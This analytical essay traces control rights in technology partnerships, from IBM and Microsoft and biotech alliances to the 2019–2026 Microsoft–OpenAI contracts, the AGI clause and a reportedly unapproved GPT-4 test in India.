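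The BIOS was a weak defence. Engineers at Compaq, a start-up in Texas, wrote new code that did the same job without copying IBM's, and in 1983 Compaq began selling a computer that ran IBM's software. The next year another company, Phoenix, started selling a similar BIOS to any manufacturer. The makers of these "clones" could buy everything else they needed, including Intel's processors and MS-DOS.

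In Teece's terms, the PC had become a generic asset. Customers could choose among dozens of manufacturers, but nearly all of their machines needed Microsoft's operating system. Each clone sold gave programmers another reason to write for MS-DOS and made Microsoft less dependent on IBM. The two companies' outside options had changed under the same 1980 contract.

IBM tried to regain control of both hardware and software. In 1985 it agreed to develop a new operating system, OS/2, with Microsoft. Two years later it introduced computers with a new internal design that competitors would need a licence to copy. Compaq and other manufacturers responded with their own shared design. Meanwhile Microsoft kept developing Windows, which ran on cheap clones and worked with customers' existing programs. Windows 3.0 sold very well in 1990, and the partnership soon broke down. IBM carried on with OS/2 alone,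 but most software companies wrote for Windows first.

By 1995 IBM needed Microsoft far more than Microsoft needed IBM. The judge in the later antitrust case found that Microsoft broke off talks over a Windows 95 licence days after IBM announced that it would put its own office software on its PCs. IBM got the licence 15 minutes before the official launch event. Ten years later it sold its PC business to Lenovo.

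Even an exclusive licence might not have saved IBM. Microsoft would probably have asked for more money, and the clone makers could have turned to a competing operating system, CP/M-86. IBM's larger problem was that others could reproduce its part of the computer cheaply, while customers and programmers became tied to Microsoft's part.

In April 2022, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, drew on this history in an internal email, writing that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become Microsoft. Elon Musk's lawyers showed the email to the jury in 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* In this comparison, Microsoft owns the hardware and risks becoming one supplier among many, while customers become attached to OpenAI's models.

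The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft had exclusive rights that IBM never obtained, and a competitor cannot build a gigawatt data centre as easily as Compaq built a PC. But OpenAI now rents computers from several companies, so it depends less on Microsoft's machines than it did in 2022. The danger Nadella described depends on whether the supply of compute catches up with demand. If it does, cloud providers could end up like the clone makers, competing on price to run somebody else's software.

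### Microsoft, Netscape and the PC makers

Microsoft now owned the asset everybody needed, but it soon faced a challenge of its own. In December 1994 a start-up called Netscape released Navigator, which quickly became the most popular web browser. Navigator ran on Windows and on competing systems, and programmers could write software to run inside it. If enough of them did, customers might stop caring which operating system their computers ran.

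Netscape relied on Microsoft for technical information and on PC makers to install its browser on new machines, and Microsoft used both against it. In June 1995 Microsoft proposed that Netscape stop competing to provide a platform for Windows programs. Netscape did not agree, and the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that Microsoft then waited until October to provide technical details that Netscape needed, causing Netscape's browser for Windows 95 to miss most of the Christmas season.

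Microsoft used its Windows licences to forbid PC makers to remove the icon for its browser, Internet Explorer, or to change what customers saw when they first switched on a computer. In 1996 Compaq removed the icon from some of its machines and promoted Netscape Navigator. Microsoft threatened to cancel Compaq's licence for Windows 95, and Compaq put the icon back. Compaq was one of the world's largest PC makers, but it had practically no alternative to Windows, and its executives believed the company could not last long without it.

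The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. Microsoft argued that because it owned the copyright in Windows, it could license the software on any terms it liked. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument, reasoning that owning property does not excuse unlawful uses of it. The court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, partly through most of the licence restrictions it imposed on PC makers. But it let Microsoft forbid them to replace the entire Windows desktop with another that started automatically, because that would have altered the copyrighted work too drastically.

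Judge Jackson had ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. The appeals court cancelled the split, and in 2002 a new judge approved a settlement that kept Microsoft as one company. The settlement required Microsoft to offer the 20 largest PC makers the same licence terms, let them install and display competing software, and stop punishing those that did. Microsoft also had to publish the technical details that its own browser and similar programs used to work with Windows. Three outside experts with access to the source code monitored whether it complied.

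Microsoft thus kept its property but lost some of the control that normally goes with it. A government could treat a cloud provider the same way, for example by forbidding it to cut off a lab whose models compete with the provider's own. But the final order against Microsoft came more than six years after its threat to Compaq, too late for Netscape, which had agreed to sell itself to AOL in November 1998.

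### What small companies give up

Individual disputes can mislead, as the Fisher Body story did for years, so it helps to look at many contracts at once, such as those in biotechnology. A small biotechnology company often has a promising drug but not the money to test it, and a large pharmaceutical company pays for the research in return for some control.

In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) examined 200 technology alliances signed between 1980 and 1995. They listed 25 rights that appeared in some contracts but not in nearly all of them, such as managing clinical trials, manufacturing the drug, delaying scientific publications and taking a board seat. They then counted how many of these rights each contract gave to the company providing the money. This measure is crude because it counts a board seat as much as the power to run the clinical trials.

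Aghion and Tirole's theory implies that a research company should keep the rights when its own effort matters most, unless it is too poor to insist on them. Lerner and Merges found that research companies with more cash tended to give up fewer rights, with a correlation of −0.21, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In their regressions, a company with very little capital gave up about ten of the 25 rights, and each additional $100 million of shareholders' equity was associated with giving up about one fewer.

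That is a modest effect, since $100 million was a large sum for these companies. Repligen, richer than most, had total assets of $41 million. The regressions explained no more than a tenth of the variation between contracts. Some results contradicted the theory. Companies with early-stage projects gave up more rights, although that is when the work is hardest to specify in a contract and a researcher's effort should be hardest to enforce. Lerner and Merges doubted that the companies had designed these alliances to maximise their joint value.

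One right on the list was the right to "shelve", or halt, a project, and the companies financing drug development nearly always got it. For each of the other 24 rights, at least 86 percent of the contracts that gave it to the financing company also gave that company the right to shelve. Their reasons were presumably commercial in most cases, but the same right would let a cautious partner stop a dangerous product.

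Lerner and Merges describe three companies that negotiated from very different positions. In 1978 ALZA, a drug-delivery company, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was losing $2 million a month. Its Swiss partner, Ciba-Geigy, got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80 percent of the votes and the right to block alliances with anybody else. ImmuLogic, an allergy company, feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic ran short of money, so it went public first, in May 1991. By December it had a deal that gave it an equal say in American marketing strategy. In 1992 Repligen and Eli Lilly divided control roughly according to expertise. Repligen led development of the main drug and kept control of manufacturing, while Lilly took marketing.

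Ciba-Geigy had almost complete formal authority over ALZA, but it could not make ALZA's researchers cooperate. They went around its middle managers or ignored their instructions, and in 1981 Ciba-Geigy gave up and sold its shares back. A cloud provider that took over a lab's board might have the same trouble with the lab's researchers.

If companies sign away rights they ought to keep because they are short of money, deals made when money is scarce should turn out worse. *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) tested this on 200 biotechnology agreements from the same years. Small companies seemed to rely more on large partners in periods when investors were not buying shares in such companies. An earlier version (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) reported that agreements from those periods that gave most of the control to the large partner were significantly less successful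 than other alliances. The companies were also unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements when the market recovered.

Weaker companies may have had weaker drugs, which would explain some of the failures but would less easily explain the renegotiations. The renegotiations suggest that both sides could see a better way to divide control once the small company could afford it.

Besides lack of money, one reason to give a partner the power to end a project is the worry that researchers will spend the partner's money on other projects. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) studied 584 biotechnology agreements. Financing companies had this worry, and they tended to get both a right to terminate and broad rights to the resulting inventions when the contract could not name a specific drug to develop. The threat of termination kept the researchers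 to the agreed work. A lab's training run is at least as hard to specify, and an investor that supplies compute may have similar worries about how the lab uses it.

Internet companies divided control in similar ways. In the late 1990s, small websites paid portals such as Yahoo and AOL to send them visitors. In *Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999*, Elfenbein and Lerner studied a random sample of 106 of these contracts, signed between 1995 and 1999, from companies' filings with the US securities regulator. They found that ownership and control broadly followed incomplete-contracts theory. They also found support for Aghion and Tirole's warning about companies short of cash and bargaining power.

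Elfenbein and Lerner (2003) studied contingent control in the same contracts in *Designing Alliance Contracts*. They counted nine kinds of target that gave one party extra rights if the other missed it. Four were technical, such as how fast a partner's pages loaded, and let the portal end or renegotiate the deal. The other five were commercial, such as how many visitors the portal delivered, and protected the partner. The median contract had one commercial target and no technical targets.

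Contracts in younger parts of the industry, where the future was harder to predict, tended to contain more targets. But for technical targets, this pattern disappeared once Elfenbein and Lerner controlled for differences between portals. A later paper, *Exclusivity, Contingent Control Rights, and the Design of Internet Portal Alliances* (Elfenbein and Lerner, 2012), reports that the more exclusively one company committed itself, the more likely the other was to have contingent rights.

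All of these targets were measurable. One contract required American Greetings, a greeting-card company, to keep its site among the most popular of its kind, as judged by an independent third party. A lab and a cloud provider could write similar terms about a model. For instance, the provider could be allowed to suspend the model if a named outside tester found that it could help with a cyberattack. The two companies would still have to agree on the tester and the test beforehand, and the contract would not cover dangers they failed to foresee.

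### How far the comparison with AI goes

Weights are as easy to copy as MS-DOS was. IBM had a working copy of DOS and still lost control of the PC, because customers wanted new versions and programs that only Microsoft and its software partners could supply. A cloud provider's copy of this year's model may likewise be worth little in two years if the lab stops sending new ones, though it can remain dangerous for much longer.

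AI deals also involve far more money. GM paid $27.6 million for most of Fisher Body, and ImmuLogic could escape a bad bargain with one sale of shares. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Very few companies can provide that much money or the computers a lab needs, so a young lab has fewer alternatives than a young drug company did. The size of the investment also constrains the cloud company, which may hesitate to shut down a lab's model after building data centres for the lab.

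The three industrial disputes were mainly about who would earn the profits. Car buyers might have paid more because of a badly placed body plant, and Microsoft's conduct left computer users with less choice, but a dangerous model could do far more harm to outsiders. The alliance studies don't help much in assessing that harm, because they measure the success of a division of control by what the partners gained. Drug companies at least had to satisfy a regulator before they could sell anything, whichever partner ran the trials, and Lilly and Repligen could not waive that requirement when they divided up their rights.

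## The Microsoft and OpenAI contracts, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI signed their first large agreement in 2019, added to it in 2021 and 2023, and changed its terms in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. In February 2026 they issued a joint statement about which terms still applied. The 36-page 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). For the later versions, outsiders rely mostly on the companies' short announcements, other evidence from the lawsuit and press reports.

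### How Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider

At first OpenAI changed cloud providers easily. It was using Amazon's cloud in 2016 when Microsoft offered it $50 million of computing over three years, and it moved to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In 2017 it wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft decided this would cost too much, so OpenAI went to Google. Microsoft was selling what Teece calls a generic asset. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips most often used for AI), according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit.

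By 2019 Scott was worried about Google's lead in AI, and OpenAI needed far more money and computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, in return for a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. It also gained approval rights over "major decisions", such as changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to investors and mergers. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had put in, and Microsoft's 85 percent share gave it a veto. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, acknowledged in court that this share later reached 98 percent. He also testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request, according to GeekWire.

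Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Before the 2021 deal, Altman wrote that OpenAI was willing to move a long way from the draft terms, much as Aghion and Tirole would expect of a research unit without cash. Over the three deals, Microsoft obtained know-how, an exclusive licence and the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, according to Nadella's testimony in Piedmont Exedra (2026). The licence excluded third parties, but OpenAI could still sell its own technology. Microsoft also got at least one set of weights, as Altman told Musk in an October 2020 text message that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3, an early language model, for use in Microsoft's own products (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

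Microsoft was becoming dependent too. It could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, and Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and therefore wanted access to the intellectual property (IP) from the partnership. Williamson described this kind of change, from many possible partners to one.

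Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent more than a year examining how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI. British merger law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from de facto control, and a move from the first to the second can count as a merger even if nobody buys the company. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and still had a high level of it, but did not have de facto control. The partnership therefore did not qualify for a merger review. *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026) reports that Nadella made a similar distinction in court, testifying that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Microsoft had many specific rights, and OpenAI kept most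 of the residual rights.

The table shows how the main terms changed. "Reported" marks terms that come from the press and not from the companies' announcements or testimony.

| Version | Models and weights | Research methods | Cloud | Revenue share | At AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Commercial licence; a copy of GPT-3 by 2020 | Some know-how, dates unclear | Azure exclusive | Not published | Microsoft gets no rights to later technology |
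| 2021 | Exclusive licence | Some know-how | Azure exclusive | Not published | As in 2019 |
| 2023 | Exclusive licence | Know-how; Microsoft staff inside OpenAI | Azure exclusive | OpenAI pays 20% (reported) | Microsoft's rights end; test of about $100 billion in profits (reported) |
| January 2025 | Licence through 2030 | Not set out separately | Microsoft may match rival offers for new capacity; API only on Azure | Payments in both directions | Not mentioned |
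| October 2025 | Exclusive until AGI; licence lasts through 2032 | Until verified AGI or 2030, whichever is first | No right to match; API only on Azure until AGI | Until verified AGI | A panel checks OpenAI's declaration |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Not mentioned | "Stateless" API only on Azure | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Non-exclusive through 2032 | Not mentioned | Any cloud; normally first on Azure | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap of $38 billion (reported); Microsoft pays nothing | Not mentioned |

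### Who could declare AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The 2019 contract defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's early agreements gave it no interest in anything OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

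The clause was a form of contingent control. A lender typically gains control when a borrower defaults, but Microsoft would have lost rights if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. The clause could also have served a safety purpose, because OpenAI's nonprofit board could have used it to keep the most powerful models away from a company with a duty to its shareholders.

But AGI would have been hard to recognise, because people disagree about what counts as "most economically valuable work". The board would also have been deciding a question in which OpenAI had a large financial interest, so Microsoft would probably have gone to court. In the meantime, OpenAI would still have been running its models on Microsoft's computers.

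The companies seem to have looked for a criterion for AGI that was easier to measure. In December 2024, The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported that the 2023 agreement contained a financial test. Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the report alongside the companies' changing descriptions of the clause.

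The test protected investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full. It had little to do with danger, since a model that helped somebody make a biological weapon might earn nothing, while a harmless one that filled in tax forms might earn $100 billion. It was also vague as a financial test, because it depended on what OpenAI's systems could earn rather than what they had earned.

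The sum may also have been growing. According to California Insider, a Microsoft memo from January 2023 set the target return on the company's $13 billion investment at $92 billion, rising by 20 percent a year plus inflation from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Four years of 20 percent increases would bring the target to about $191 billion, not counting inflation. If the AGI test rose with the target, it would have become harder for OpenAI to meet each year.

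In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI still had to make the declaration, so the panel could reject a claim but apparently could not begin a review on its own. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

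The April 2026 announcement does not mention AGI. OpenAI (2026) promised in it to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from those words that the AGI clause was no longer in force. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, came to the same conclusion. The next table compares what AGI would have changed under the October terms with what the companies announced in April.

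| Term in October 2025 | Effect of AGI under that term | April 2026 announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusivity ends, but the licence continues through 2032 | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| API only on Azure | Ends | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | End | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | End | Not mentioned |
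| Compute limits on Microsoft's own AGI work with OpenAI's IP | End | Not mentioned |

The reporters' inference is therefore sound for the payments and the exclusivity, which are worth the most money. It is less certain for research methods, because a verified declaration of AGI might still end Microsoft's rights to them. GeekWire reported that the April deal removed a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models, but Microsoft had already secured rights six months earlier to models built after AGI.

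### Reading the October 2025 terms

Microsoft's rights to those later models come "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement does not define the phrase, which could mean filters on answers, limits on who may use the models, or tests before Microsoft receives a copy. It also does not name anyone to decide what is appropriate. The owner would normally decide, but OpenAI owns the model and Microsoft owns the computers that run Microsoft's copy. The April announcement omits the phrase, and the companies have not said whether the condition still applies.

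The definition of "research IP" is narrow. It covers the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, along with models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI. For other models, it does not cover the architecture (the design of the calculation), the weights, or the code for running and fine-tuning them. Microsoft keeps its rights to these when its rights to research IP end, so it could lose the right to learn how OpenAI trained a new model and still be entitled to the finished weights.

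Lockwood, who summarised the terms, finds the distinction between research and non-research IP unclear. For example, the wording suggests that a model OpenAI keeps for its own use, including its weights, counts as research IP, so Microsoft's rights to it would last until 2030 at the latest. If OpenAI then released the model, it would presumably no longer count as research IP, and Microsoft's rights would run through 2032.

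The October terms also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. According to The Decoder, its earlier agreement had barred this until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to pursue AGI before anyone declared it, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", presumably upper limits on the computing used in training. Such limits are much easier to check than a declaration of AGI. But the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of 2025, so they would not have restricted Microsoft at first. They also imply that Microsoft may build its own models with OpenAI's technology, since otherwise there would be nothing to limit. Microsoft does train its own models and released new ones in November 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*).

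Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had allowed it to match any rival's offer to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity. Such a right discourages rivals from bidding, because they may spend months preparing an offer that Microsoft then matches. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, nearly twice the $135 billion value of Microsoft's 27 percent stake in the company. The promise protects Microsoft's investment in data centres, much as General Motors' promise to buy its closed car bodies from Fisher protected Fisher's investment in factories. The announcement gives no schedule for the purchases and leaves unclear whether OpenAI would owe less if it had to halt a model. If it would owe the same, the commitment makes halting a model more expensive.

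OpenAI also gained the right to release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria, and to sell API access to American national security customers on any cloud. Both rights let OpenAI's models run in more places outside Microsoft's control.

### What a non-exclusive licence allows

A non-exclusive licence lets its holder use something but gives it no right to stop others from using it. From April 2026, OpenAI could license the same model to Amazon or Google, and Microsoft could not object that it had exclusive rights. Unless the contract allows it, a non-exclusive licensee normally cannot pass the licence on to another company. Microsoft clearly has some permission to resell, because it sells OpenAI's models to Azure customers.

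The change did not restrict Microsoft's own use of the models. Its licence now lasts through 2032, two years longer than under the January 2025 terms, and OpenAI cannot end it early just because it has found a better partner. It is less clear whether Microsoft may retrain the models. The October terms gave it rights to the weights and the fine-tuning code, which are much of what a company needs to modify a model, but the announcements do not list what it may do with them. AWS, by contrast, holds copies of Claude without comparable rights to Anthropic's IP, according to BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an analysis by a law firm partner.

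Microsoft can also affect who uses a model. In November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that the Chinese company ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, mainly to use OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had a general right to refuse Azure customers, it could have refused this one. It may have a narrower right that doesn't cover this case, or it may prefer not to use its right against its largest supplier.

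### Whether OpenAI could take a model back

If OpenAI discovers that a model already running on Azure is dangerous, it can switch the model off in ChatGPT and its own API. But Microsoft has its own copy, which it can use to keep running its products, such as the Copilot assistant, and the service it sells to Azure customers.

In their announcements, the companies do not say whether OpenAI may recall a model from Microsoft, how much notice it would have to give, whether Microsoft must stop using a model that OpenAI has withdrawn elsewhere, or whether Microsoft may suspend an OpenAI model over a safety concern. The full contract may well cover these questions, since software licences often contain terms on suspension and security. If the contract has no such terms, OpenAI could ask Microsoft to stop, withhold future models at the risk of breaking the contract, or go to court. Microsoft would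 have good reasons to agree, including its reputation and its possible liability for harm, but it would lose revenue and might think OpenAI too cautious.

After the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt releases of new models, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. This is stronger than a promise by managers, because the committee answers to a foundation with a charitable mission. However, the Foundation also owned 26 percent of the for-profit company, a stake worth about $130 billion, so it too loses money when OpenAI delays a profitable model.

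The description of the committee's power covers new releases and does not mention copies that Microsoft already holds. The companies' announcements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026 do not mention the committee at all, so there is no public basis for assuming that it can order Microsoft to shut down a model. The committee might have some influence through OpenAI, if OpenAI has a right of recall, or through the joint safety board the two companies set up earlier.

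Microsoft may still get access to a model that OpenAI decides not to release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the October 2025 definition, a model kept for internal use is research IP, to which Microsoft has rights until 2030 or until AGI is verified. Having these rights does not prove that Microsoft has received the weights, and the April amendment may have changed the rule. Still, to keep a dangerous model in one place, a committee would need power over transfers to partners as well as public releases.

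### Bargaining power and outside options

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft became less restrictive as OpenAI found other suppliers of computing power. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a data-centre project with partners including Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. On the same day, Microsoft announced that it had exchanged its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal. That summer OpenAI agreed to run some of its services on Google's cloud. In October Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal too.

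In February 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said that the October terms still applied. "Stateless" API requests, in which the model keeps no memory of earlier ones, would have to run on Azure even when they resulted from the partnership with Amazon. The restriction lasted two months. Foley writes that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not sue, and that the April amendment seemed to formally approve what was already happening.

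In October 2026, Google Cloud became the third large American cloud to offer OpenAI's models. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that Google would sell them alongside its own Gemini models, and that customers could pay with money they had already committed to spend with Google. The service started as a private preview, according to *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026). Selling through more clouds strengthens OpenAI's position if Microsoft threatens to cut it off. But if each cloud runs its own copy of a model, OpenAI needs more hosts to cooperate when it wants to withdraw a dangerous one.

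The order of events fits the theory, since OpenAI usually found an alternative first and got better terms afterwards. Microsoft also gained from the changes. It received the $250 billion commitment in exchange for giving up the right of first refusal, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue when it gave up exclusivity. It could also now develop AGI itself and was working with Anthropic, which gave it outside options. With alternatives on both sides, the companies appear to have moved towards the kind of separate ownership that did better than a single owner in the earlier numerical example.

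The two companies still depend heavily on each other. Nair and Dey reported for Reuters in March 2026 that OpenAI had warned investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". BCLP argues that contract terms are easier to change than technical ties, because moving a model to different chips takes a lot of engineering. According to Foley, OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or roughly $281 billion. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still owed $6 billion. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) puts Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion in the following quarter, nearly 11 percent of its total. Carrying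 out a threat to switch off OpenAI's computers would therefore be expensive for Microsoft.

Besides outside options, regulators' worries about Microsoft's hold over OpenAI were an influence. One analyst told Foley that the April amendment should help distract the regulators. A company that expects an antitrust case may give up exclusivity even if its partner has no alternative.

### Whether OpenAI sold a safety right

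In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a social purpose. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. Half of a $40 billion investment by SoftBank also depended on the restructuring, which added to the pressure on OpenAI. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* concludes that this gave Microsoft significant leverage. When the negotiations ended, OpenAI could restructure and buy computing freely, and Microsoft had rights to models built after AGI.

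On this evidence, OpenAI agreed in a commercial deal to give up a right that might have protected the public. Before October 2025, its board could in principle have declared AGI and kept later models from Microsoft. Afterwards, Microsoft would receive them anyway, subject to guardrails that the companies have not described. In the earlier example of the lab and the provider, such a right could also be traded away. The announcements do not show how much OpenAI got for this right, because the companies negotiated everything together.

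The rival explanation is that the clause was unworkable and the companies were right to drop it. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. Nadella had also dismissed the idea of a company declaring its own AGI milestone. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that by April 2026 both companies wanted clearer financial terms and more freedom to make deals with others. Investors find it hard to value a company whose largest partner might lose its revenue share on an unpredictable date. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) forecasts that OpenAI will reach the $38 billion cap on its payments around 2028, a forecast that would have been nearly impossible to make under the old terms.

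The clause was also a weak safeguard. It only determined whether Microsoft would get a powerful model, and did not require OpenAI to test the model, delay it or switch it off. A declaration of AGI might have left OpenAI in a lawsuit with its main supplier when it most needed help with security. Some people might prefer Microsoft to have access, so that a second company could examine the model.

The case for certainty explains the April 2026 changes better than the October 2025 extension of Microsoft's licence. By April, the main effects AGI still had under the contracts concerned money and exclusivity, and replacing those provisions with fixed terms did the public little harm. The companies could have set dates and a cap for the payments while still excluding the most powerful models from Microsoft's licence, perhaps with an independent panel to decide which models were too dangerous to share.

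## Two tests of the arrangement: the GPT-4 trial in India and the 2023 board crisis

The contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI set out many rights, but two events give a better idea of who could use them in practice. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an unreleased OpenAI model on the public without approval from the companies' joint safety board. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him five days later.

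### The joint safety board

In October 2023, Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board to the British government, which had asked about its safety policies before an international summit. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023) states that Microsoft and OpenAI established the board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in products.

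For each review, staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. The file could include results from outside evaluations and from adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The board also reviewed the model's capabilities. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks. According to the submission, the joint board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

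This sounds like a shared veto, although Microsoft didn't call it one. In describing the board, Microsoft left out the thresholds, the members, the voting rules and what would happen if one company went ahead without a review.

### The test in India

Fortune (2023) reported in February that users in India seemed to have encountered Microsoft's new Bing chatbot months before its launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, gave a more serious account in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald. He said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board found out from reports of Bing acting strangely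 towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft's wider release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this. He said that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. The mention of a predecessor is odd, because Microsoft had told the British government that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. Microsoft may also have changed its account, because a later version of the article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says that Shaw "initially denied" the claims.

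Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that it was his only specific complaint in the article. But other evidence supports parts of it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found public tests of a Microsoft chatbot in India from November 2022, with problems much like those that embarrassed the company when it launched the new Bing the following February. This evidence does not establish which model the chatbot used.

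Later reporting identified the model as GPT-4. In 2025, Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had tested it in India without the joint board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors learned this from an employee after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker used internal documents and more than 100 interviews to report that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had proceeded anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The two investigations may share some sources, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

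The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft added little about India. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that Altman had falsely claimed a model did not need the safety board's review before its launch in India, according to a court report reposted by SarkariForms. But the report identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, and probably conflates two events.

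Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave clearer testimony about a new model. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers did not think the model needed to go to the safety board, but the general counsel, Jason Kwon, gave a different account when she checked with him, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book. If these accounts are right, OpenAI as well as Microsoft treated the reviews as optional.

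### Why the shared veto failed

Microsoft could run the test alone because it owned the search engine and the computers, and a few of its teams had access to OpenAI's code and model weights, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Lokmat Times carried. The safety board held nothing that Microsoft lacked, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms the board had formal authority at most, and Microsoft had real authority. The board was even weaker than the busy boss in their theory, who at least knows that somebody is proposing a project.

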